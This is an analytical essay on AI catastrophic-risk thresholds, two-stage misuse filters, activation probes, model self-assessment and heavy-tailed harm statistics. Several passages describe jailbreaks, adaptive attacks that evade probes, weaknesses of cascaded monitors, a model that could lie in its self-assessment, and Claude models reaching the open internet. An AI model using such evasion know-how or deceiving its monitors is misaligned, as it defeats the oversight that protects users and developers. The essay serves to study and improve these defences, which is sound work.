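California has passed an AI law that focuses on severe harm. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. It took effect on January 1, 2026. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, the definition of catastrophic risk includes a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The definition also covers $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the kinds of conduct involved, including expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention,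 and escape from the developer's control.

The law quantifies severity but describes probability only with adjectives such as "material". Two developers could agree that an attack would kill 100 people, disagree by a factor of 1,000 about its likelihood, and be unable to tell from the definition whether the risk was material.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with SB 53, uses a similar threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the threshold covers only extreme events. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, those deaths would not meet it.

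OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they can do. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second tier if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. The tiers don't depend on how often users ask for such help. OpenAI also builds in a margin for error, and has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards.

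The bar is much higher in OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, which defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework.

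Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines catastrophic risks as those of the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and gives no numerical cutoff. The company handles SB 53's definition in separate documents. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI systems that could use sabotage to irreversibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. This includes sabotage that kills nobody at the time, which a count of deaths in one incident could miss.

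### Where to stop

Kapoor and Narayanan challenge people who favour restrictions to say where they would stop. The same challenge applies to designing around the worst cases, since somebody can always imagine a worse one. A developer can answer by stating a limit in advance, such as a maximum CVaR at a given level or a tolerable probability of catastrophe per year. Once there is good evidence that a system is within the limit, the developer can stop adding safeguards, and anyone who wants more has to argue for a stricter limit.

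Such a limit is very hard to verify. Suppose a developer will accept a one in 10,000 chance per year of a catastrophe. At 2.5 billion queries a day, the probability per query must be below about one in nine quadrillion. To show this by the rule of three, the developer would need 30,000 years of traffic without a catastrophe. Even if only one query in 100,000 is dangerous, and the developer tests on nothing else, they would need about 270 billion tests without a catastrophe. The developer would have to rely on other evidence, such as proof that several safeguards fail independently or that the model lacks access to anything it could use to cause a catastrophe.

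The companies have not given a clear stopping point. The section on accepting risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to the scale and probability of harm and to "appropriate safety margins", but sets no numerical limit. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that policy's second version, describes the level of assurance required as very unclear. Even deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can require judgment. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective assessments than it would like.

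Other industries deal with this problem by requiring a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should ideally have one before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

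## The case for extra checking only where a query looks dangerous

If one query in 100,000 is dangerous, a developer who checks every query equally carefully spends 99.999% of the effort on harmless ones. Under the third position, every query gets a quick check, and only those that look dangerous get a slower one that takes more effort.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that having a second, comparably capable language model check every conversation could double the cost of a service. If the second model checked only one conversation in 100, it would add about 1%. For the same extra cost, a developer could give every query a check that costs a hundredth as much as the answer, or give only the most suspicious 1% of queries a check that costs as much as the answer. If nearly all the danger is in those suspicious queries, the second option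 should catch much more of it.

Developers can add extra checks for queries that look dangerous without giving up other safeguards. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey published in August 2026, lists monitoring as one of five current practices, alongside filtering the training data, further training to make the model behave well, controlling who has access, and testing before release.

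### The arithmetic of a cascade

Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) screens everything using little computation and passes only suspicious cases to a classifier that uses more. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to Paul Viola and Michael Jones, who used it in 2001 to detect objects such as faces in photographs. A face detector has to examine a huge number of small patches in each picture, almost none of which contain a face. Viola and Jones rejected the vast majority of patches with a test that needed very little computation, and ran more demanding tests only on the ambiguous ones.

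With a language model, the first stage gives each query a suspicion score, and two thresholds determine what happens next:

1. If the score is at or below the lower threshold, the system clears the query and the model answers as usual.
2. If the score is between the thresholds, the system escalates the query to the second stage, which decides.
3. If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system blocks the query without a second opinion.

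Let c₁ be the cost of the first stage, c₂ the cost of the second, and e the share of queries that the first stage escalates. The average cost per query is c₁ + e × c₂.

Detection follows a similar formula. Suppose the first stage blocks a share b of the dangerous queries outright and escalates a share m, and the second stage catches a share r of those escalated. The cascade then catches b + m × r of the dangerous queries. Since r can't be more than 1, the total can't be more than b + m. Queries the first stage clears never reach the second, so if the first stage clears 10% of dangerous queries, even a perfect second stage would leave that 10% undetected.

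A developer can reduce the loss by lowering the threshold for escalation, which escalates more queries. A mistaken escalation uses some extra computation but, unlike a mistaken refusal, doesn't deny a user an answer. The first stage can therefore be useful even if nearly all the queries it escalates are harmless.

### Anthropic's two-stage filter

Anthropic has published figures for a cascade that guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trains these "Constitutional Classifiers" on synthetic examples based on a written set of rules, the constitution. The 2025 version used one classifier for the query and another for the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its usefulness.

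Testers had found attacks that worked because each of the two classifiers saw only half of the exchange. As a first improvement, the researchers replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer as the model writes it and takes the query into account. It used 50% more compute than the pair.

They then built a cascade whose first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the first stage uses one unit of compute per query and the second uses three, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units per query, and the first stage accounts for 1/1.3 of that, or 77%.

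Running the second stage on every query would take three units of compute, so the formula predicts that the cascade will cut compute by a factor of 2.3. Cunningham and colleagues report a 5.4-fold reduction relative to the exchange classifier, but they also switched to a newer second-stage classifier, which would have cut compute threefold by itself. The cascade therefore accounts for a factor of only about 1.8.

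The first stage accounts for 77% of this design's compute, so even if it never escalated anything, the total would fall only from 1.3 units to 1. To save more, the researchers needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

### How a probe works

Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers carry information about what the text means, often including whether it concerns something harmful. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input these activations, which the model already has to compute to answer.

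The simplest type, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the sum into a probability: p = σ(w · x + b). Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training finds weights that give high probabilities to harmful examples and low probabilities to harmless ones.

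Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much computation it takes to check the activations of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The check uses one multiplication and one addition per activation, which comes to 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

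Training a probe to score every token takes some care because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and two exchanges can begin with the same harmless words before one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening. The researchers avoided this by giving the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so the probe could give the opening a low score without much penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens to prevent one odd word from causing a flag.

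About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe in a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teaming. A separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, did slightly better and flagged fewer harmless scientific requests. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone or averaging the scores of two separate classifiers.

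### What the final system achieved

In the final system, a probe scores every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's. The probe has no upper threshold, so it can't block anything by itself.

Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would do without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges were flagged, so the probe would have been a very poor filter on its own at that threshold.

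In comparing the four systems, Cunningham and colleagues call an attack "high-risk" if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions about these weapons, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Cost relative to last generation | High-risk attacks found | Red-team attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
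| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. A factor of about three comes from the newer classifier, and the remaining factor of about 14 comes from the probe and cascade. If the last-generation system still added 23% to compute, the final one would add less than 1%.

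The drop in refusals is less impressive than it looks. The 0.38% figure comes from the original 2025 system, while the last-generation system in the table refused only 0.073%. Both intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

The robustness results are encouraging but rest on very few events. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to discover. No attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. If high-risk attacks had been as frequent as in the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 of them on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The researchers also changed the questions, the payments to testers and the model being protected between some of the rounds. The data are therefore consistent with the final system being about as robust as its two predecessors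 while using a fraction of the computation, but they can't show that it is more robust.

According to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on most questions in a field) for the two-stage cascade without the probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Such tools have since improved. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants together. The comparison used its biological weapons classifiers. Hours of human effort may therefore be a poor guide to how long a filter would withstand somebody with similar tools.

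### Long inputs and adaptive attackers

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests can be hard to detect because they closely resemble legitimate security work and even ordinary programming. The probes read only the model's input. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

The simpler designs failed on very long inputs. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and a linear probe that averaged its score over the whole input missed 99% of attacks, since one dangerous request hardly changes the average. A more elaborate design that gave some tokens more weight missed 88%. Training on long inputs largely solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. The researchers found a cheaper solution by averaging over windows of ten tokens and using the highest result. The table compares this probe with Gemini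 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job.

| Type of attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short, single request | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Request inside a very long input | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversation that turns malicious gradually | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests that another model rewrote to evade detection | 42.5% | 20.7% |

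The probe does remarkably well on the first, second and fourth rows, given that it uses less than a ten-thousandth as much compute as the language model. The last row is the most worrying for a cascade. An attacker who can get a low score from the probe never faces the language model, which would miss a fifth of the attacks in this row anyway. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

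A cascade of the two had a lower overall error rate than either alone when it sent about 8% of cases to the language model, though the error bars are wide. The researchers also report that a cascade can beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at roughly 1/50 of its cost. By the cost formula, if all inputs were equally long, using the language model on 8% of cases would cost about 1/12 as much as using it on every case. The 1/50 figure probably comes from a setting that escalates fewer cases, or from escalated inputs being much shorter than average.

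Alfano, Stein and colleagues describe a newer probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a November 2026 paper from the company Reflection AI. The probe updates a small internal state at every token, so each score reflects what came earlier in the session. They trained it on more than a million pieces of conversations in which a model worked as an agent, with the harmful and harmless parts labelled separately. They then set its thresholds to flag at most 5% of a challenging set of harmless sessions.

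At that setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, while a general-purpose language model, Kimi K3, caught 72.7% by reading the text. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%. The language models also did better on isolated requests when the researchers allowed few false positives. The probe's advantage seems to come from specialised training on long sessions, so it may not carry over to every kind of query.

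The researchers also replayed attacks that an automated red-teaming agent had carried out against Reflection AI's model. The estimated share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested still had at least one undetected success. The attacking agent had also never encountered the probe, and an attacker who could practise against it would presumably do better.

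Alfano and colleagues also measured a probe's overhead in practice, which is higher than one would expect from the number of operations. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on the same hardware as the model cut output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss in output to 0.6%, but required five processors instead of four.

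### Having the model assess its own conversation

Anthropic has another way to reuse work the model has already done. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short hidden instruction after each of Claude's answers. Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with one sentence of explanation. The servers still hold the processed conversation in memory, so the system only has to process the short instruction and generate a few tokens. A Chinese news report on the method, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), gives the extra computation as under 2%.

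On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another AI model, so a harmful conversation that both systems fail to flag doesn't count as a miss. Such cases may be common, because Claude learned to make these assessments from examples produced by a stronger Claude model.

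The method works better as models improve. In a test of four model sizes that 凤凰网 describes, the share of violations caught at a 1% false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. Self-assessment also worked on unfamiliar kinds of misuse. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, detection of the missing category hardly fell.

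One objection to self-assessment is that the model may be the wrong judge. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a separate classifier, though less capable, hasn't been exposed to whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate. Self-assessment requires the model that was just deceived to recognize the deception. A model that deliberately deceives its users could also lie in its self-assessment.

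Consistent with this objection, 凤凰网 reports that using self-assessment to block attacks as they happen would only reduce their success rate from 79% to 54%. The report instead attributes this to attackers learning from each block which wording triggered it, so they can keep trying new wording. Anthropic runs the method in the background rather than using it to block anything, groups the flags by customer every night, and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to the safety team.

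Zhang and colleagues say that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. 凤凰网 reports that the method found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and that Anthropic sent evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

### What to do after a flag

The right threshold for flagging a query depends on the action that follows. Let F be the harm done by acting on a harmless query, H the harm prevented by acting on a dangerous one, and p the probability that the query is dangerous. Acting is worthwhile if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently if p is above F/(F + H). If a mistaken refusal does one unit of harm and a correct one prevents 1,000, the developer should refuse whenever the probability of danger is above about 0.1%. A response that inconveniences harmless users less can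 have a lower threshold.

Refusal prevents the harm immediately, but it denies harmless users the whole answer and gives an attacker the feedback described above. Fallback, which means handing the query to a less capable model, still gives harmless users some help. It works only if the weaker model can't provide the dangerous help, so it is a sensible response to requests for advanced cyberattacks but a poor one when even a simple answer could do harm, such as when a user is thinking about suicide.

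When a query suggests that the user is in danger, the system can offer help. Anthropic has a classifier on Claude.ai that looks for signs that a user may be at risk of suicide or self-harm and directs them to professional support. A false positive means that someone sees a message they didn't need, so the threshold for showing it can be very low.

A developer can also have the model reason for longer before it answers. If the model used ten times as much computation on 5.5% of queries, the share that Anthropic's probe escalated, total computation would rise by about 50%. If it did so only on the 0.05% that the whole system flagged, the total would rise by less than half a percent. Longer reasoning should help most when the model has the information it needs but might misjudge it, for example when a user mentions a medical condition early in a long conversation. It can't reveal an intention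 that the user has hidden.

Human review suits cases that need judgment or investigation, but people can read very little of the traffic. If a system flagged 0.05% of 2.5 billion daily queries, reviewers would face 1.25 million flags a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 13,000 people working eight-hour days.

Reviewers therefore need a cascade of their own. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic used in 2026 after discovering the lapse. A Claude model searched what people had written in the affected chats and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and deliberate red-teaming explained all but 62 of the rest. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This result depends on the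 model's initial search, since the article doesn't mention anyone reading a sample of the transcripts the model had cleared.

### When no single query looks dangerous

A cascade can only respond to danger that its first stage detects. In the example of the painkiller and the rare kidney condition, neither the query nor the answer looks suspicious, so the first stage doesn't escalate the query. The same is true of many made-up facts. If the model does something harmful in response to an ordinary query, a classifier can catch it only if it reads the answer as well as the query.

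Misuse can also be invisible in any one conversation. A click farm, which produces fake online activity for money, might send thousands of requests that would each be harmless alone. Anthropic looks for such patterns with "hierarchical summarization", in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. Anthropic gives the model a list of potential harms to look for, but also instructs it to flag overtly harmful use that the list doesn't describe. People then review the most concerning cases.

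Combining weak evidence about the same account can be very effective. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless queries and catches 78% of harmful ones. A harmless user who sends 100 queries will get one flag on average and has only about a one in 300 chance of getting five or more. A user who sends ten harmful queries among 100 will get almost nine flags on average. The detector is far too inaccurate to justify refusing any single query, but counting its flags separates these two users well.

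This calculation assumes that false positives are independent, which they often aren't. A security researcher may ask about attacks all day and get dozens of flags. According to 凤凰网, administrators can deal with this by telling the self-assessment system which research they have authorised. The calculation also assumes that all the queries come from one account, so someone who spreads them across 20 accounts, or several companies' models, is much harder to detect.

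Looking for misuse across conversations requires someone to store them, and some business customers don't allow AI companies to store their data. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic has begun a public beta of a tool for these customers. The tool looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

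Checks across many conversations also tend to come late. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a two-stage search for cases in which Claude models had reached the open internet. The first stage picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for closer review, but Anthropic didn't find a January incident until August. A day's delay may be acceptable for a scam that takes thousands of messages, because closing the account still prevents most of the harm. But closing the account doesn't help if a single answer has already given somebody the missing step for a weapon.

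## How much of the total harm comes from rare events

Checking a few suspicious queries closely will prevent most of the harm only if a few failures cause most of it. If harm is spread fairly evenly across many failures, the average failure rate is a good guide to total harm, and a developer should probably work on ordinary behaviour. If harm is heavy-tailed, the failure rate can fall year after year while total harm rises. The heavy tail here is in the severity of failures, though the probability of failure can be heavy-tailed too.

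### How a power law concentrates harm

The usual model of a heavy tail is a power law. If X is the harm one failure does and m is the smallest harm the model covers, then for any x of at least m:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

Each doubling of x cuts the probability by a factor of 2^a, so a smaller a means a heavier tail. In an exponential distribution, by contrast, each fixed addition to x cuts the probability by a constant factor, which makes very large harms far rarer.

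To find the share of total harm caused by the worst fraction p of failures, let t be the level of harm those failures exceed. Setting (m/t)^a = p gives t = m × p^(−1/a). When a is above 1, the average harm is m × a/(a − 1) across all failures and t × a/(a − 1) across those above t. The worst fraction's share of the total is therefore p × t/m, which equals p^(1 − 1/a).

| Distribution of harm | Share from worst 5% | Share from worst 1% | Share from worst one in a million |
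|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 20% | 6% | 0.0015% |
| Power law, a = 2 | 22% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Power law, a = 1.5 | 37% | 22% | 1% |
| Power law, a = 1.1 | 76% | 66% | 28% |

If a developer eliminated the mildest 95% of a model's failures, the failure rate would fall twentyfold. Total harm would fall by 80% under the exponential distribution but by only 24% at a = 1.1.

When a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. At a = 1, failures that do twice as much harm are half as common, so those that do 1 to 2 units of harm add as much to the mean as those that do 2 to 4, or 4 to 8. The model has no upper limit on harm, so these equal amounts add up to infinity. Below a = 1, each range adds more than the one before it.

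Even when the mean harm is finite, past averages tend to understate it because most records are too short to include the worst events. When the tail exponent a is between 1 and 2, the chance that a long record's average falls below the true mean is about 1/a, which is 67% at a = 1.5 and 91% at a = 1.1. If a = 1.1 and the minimum harm m is 1 unit, the true mean is 11 units. A record of 1,000 failures has a 37% chance of containing none worse than 533 units, and the average harm in such records is about 5 units.

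### Deaths in terrorist attacks

Terrorism has much better records than AI misuse. In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) analysed 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007 to find out whether the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a statistical fluke. Those attacks killed 2,749 people in New York, by the count they used. The next largest attack in the data, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500.

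The researchers removed 9/11 from the data and drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks. They fitted a power law to the larger attacks in each sample, usually those that killed at least ten people, and calculated the chance that the period would include at least one attack as large as 9/11. They repeated this with the stretched exponential and the log-normal, whose tails eventually become thinner than a power law's.

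| Curve | Chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, attacks with ten or more deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point chosen for each sample | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

A 9/11-sized attack was therefore not an outlier on any of these curves, even though under the first power law only one in 37,000 deadly attacks would be that large. The data could not show which curve was right. For 2012 to 2021, the forecast chance of another attack that large ranged from 19% to 46% with about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and from 4% to 12% with 400 a year.

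Clauset and Woodard report a density exponent of 2.4, which describes how common attacks of exactly a given size are. The survival exponent a, which describes how common attacks above a given size are, is always one lower, so their a is 1.4. The worst 1% of attacks with ten or more deaths would therefore account for about 27% of the deaths in such attacks. Mistaking 2.4 for a would give 7%. For international attacks alone, the density exponent was 1.93, so a was 0.93 and the mean would be infinite if the power law went on forever.

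In *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars*, Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018) found similar patterns when they fitted power laws to 273 armed conflicts and 60 terrorist groups. The values of a clustered around 1.5, though for the conflicts the middle 95% ran from 0.6 to 3.0. Power laws fitted to a third of the conflicts predicted the mix of event sizes in the rest better than log-normal curves did. In 50 conflicts, no event had killed more than 20 people. The researchers warn that such conflicts could still produce much larger events, so the lack of large events so far is weak evidence of a thin tail.

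Terrorism may still be a poor model for AI misuse. These data cover only attacks that killed somebody, whereas most attempts to misuse a chatbot probably come to nothing. One jailbreak can also help many attackers at once. Biological attacks, which worry AI developers most, have been rare at every size, so the data contain little about them. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (White, 2013) objects to predicting rare events from past history alone. Clauset and Woodard agree that their assumption of a stable process is unlikely to hold in the long term, and it is even less likely to hold for AI, because a new model can suddenly give people abilities they lacked. The terrorism data are good evidence that deliberate harm varies enormously in scale, but they don't supply a value of *a* for AI.

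### Losses from cyberattacks and software failures

Cyber incidents are a closer comparison, since they involve software that many organisations share. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events with more than one victim. It found over 150 events that did less than $1 billion of damage, plus four known catastrophes above that level. It measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims available from that year, because insurance payments are a distorted measure of actual losses.

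The density exponent was 1.74, so a is 0.74 and the mean would be infinite if the power law never ended. Events ten times as large are about 5.5 times as rare, so each tenfold range of sizes adds about 1.8 times as much expected loss as the range below it. One of the paper's equations has 1.74 where 0.74 belongs, but its answer of 5.5 is correct for 0.74.

Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event the size of the MOVEit breach, the largest in their data, should happen about every four years. One 100 times as large should happen every 206 years, and one 1,000 times as large every 906 years. If MOVEit cost $2 billion, the figure they use for their worst case, events of these three sizes would cost an average of roughly $0.5 billion, $1 billion and $2.2 billion a year. Most of the expected loss would come from events larger than any in the data.

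This extrapolation is very uncertain, since the 206-year estimate has a standard deviation of 621 years. A log-normal curve and a power law with a cut-off both fitted slightly but not significantly better than the pure power law, and both make the largest events much rarer. Henderson and colleagues chose the pure power law because they wanted a worst case. They also expect people to limit the damage once an attack is under way, as companies did during NotPetya by switching off computers it hadn't yet reached.

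Losses can also be very uneven without following a power law. In one set of cryptocurrency thefts and exploits, fewer than 50 incidents accounted for about 80% of the losses. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) describes the pattern as a power law, but the test result it reports (p < 0.001) would normally be evidence against a power law.

### Fewer AI incidents per use, but larger losses

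The insurance report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) estimates that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did the analysis and has an interest in AI being insurable.

The estimate divides an index of incidents by an index of use. The incident index is the average of four series:

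- incidents involving generative AI in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news reports;
- OpenAI's disclosures, such as content it removed or reported to the authorities;
- Anthropic's disclosures, including the number of accounts it banned;
- lawsuits over generative AI, of which there were 173 in the three years.

The use index combines the number of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models processed, and business spending on model access, which counts twice. The analysts set each series to 1 in 2023 where they had data for that year. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the use index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to 19.6% of their 2023 level.

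The analysts then recalculated the ratio, leaving out each series and each pair of series in turn. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception left out both the Incident Database and the lawsuits, and relied on company disclosures that barely existed for 2023.

These checks test whether one or two series account for the result, but they can't correct a bias that most of the series share. Trout and colleagues suspect that the Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents as AI failures become less newsworthy, which would exaggerate the improvement. Company disclosures count attempts that the company stopped as well as actual harm, and they rise when a company gets better at detection. The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message fell by about 12% between 2024 and 2025, as actions grew 5.1-fold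 and messages grew 5.8-fold.

The largest losses seem to be growing. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline had to honour. In 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google over false statements by its AI search feature that allegedly cost Wolf River tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have also filed wrongful death suits against AI companies, which Trout and colleagues think could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

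Larger record losses don't prove that the tail has become heavier. If the number of incidents grows 3.77-fold and nothing else changes, the largest loss will typically be 2.4 times as large at a = 1.5, or 3.3 times at a = 1.1. The jump from a refund to tens of millions is far bigger than that, but Trout and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, not from systematic data on losses. They also say that the 80% fall in incidents per unit of use doesn't show how losses are distributed. If the average harm per incident had grown fivefold, harm per unit of use would not have fallen.

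### How concentrated recorded AI harm is

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses how harm is spread across 1,498 incidents in the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates each incident's severity from 0 to 5 for ten types of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated 1 and only ten were rated 5.

How much of the harm those ten incidents account for depends on how much worse a higher rating is than a lower one. If a 5 is five times as bad as a 1, they account for about 4% of the two groups' combined harm. If each level is ten times as bad as the one below, they account for 99%. The ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank incidents without measuring how far apart the levels are, so we can't tell from them which figure is closer.

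Giudici and colleagues work within this limit by measuring how unevenly incidents are spread over the severity levels. Environmental harm gets the highest score, 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, and malicious content gets the lowest, 0.36. But environmental harm scores highest largely because nearly all its incidents are rated at the bottom of the severity scale. The score is useful for comparing patterns of ratings, but it doesn't estimate what share of total harm comes from the worst incidents.

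There may also be too few severe incidents to analyse. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that 96% of recorded incidents with autonomous vehicles were negligible or minor and only three were "substantial", so weighting them by severity added little. News coverage is also uneven. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of 54,386 AI incidents drawn from the news, averages about five reports per incident, but a few incidents have far more. A database that relies on the news will tend to include dramatic failures and miss quiet ones. If most of the missing incidents are small, the recorded ones will make harm look more concentrated than it is, though missing a large incident, such as a fraud that the victim keeps secret, has the opposite effect.

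Grading a model's mistakes directly is a more controlled approach. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, gave 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models and had other models grade each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication). For 17 models, severe errors were more common than an exponential curve would predict. None followed a pure power law, and Wang notes that the behavior of an unlimited tail can't be inferred from a scale with a maximum.

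Wang summarises each model with a number b, borrowed from the study of earthquakes. Each extra point of severity divides the number of errors at least that severe by 10^b. If every point meant ten times as much harm, b would equal a. The values run from about 0.6 to 1.3, so on that assumption the mean harm would be infinite for some models and finite for others. If every point meant only a fixed amount of extra harm, the same data would imply a much thinner tail. The scale measures how wrong an answer is, and a badly wrong answer, such as a confident fabrication about a minor poet, may do no harm.

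Wang also tested whether small mistakes can predict large ones by using errors on easy questions to forecast the number of severe errors on hard ones. The forecast was too low for 17 models and too high for none, because harder questions made errors of every severity more common. A developer who extrapolates from mild failures in ordinary use could underestimate severe failures in the same way.

### What experts expect

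Because there is so little data on severe harm, some researchers have asked experts to estimate the risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause harm at different levels of severity by late 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage.

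The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments continued their current practices. They gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance. With practical safeguards in place, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

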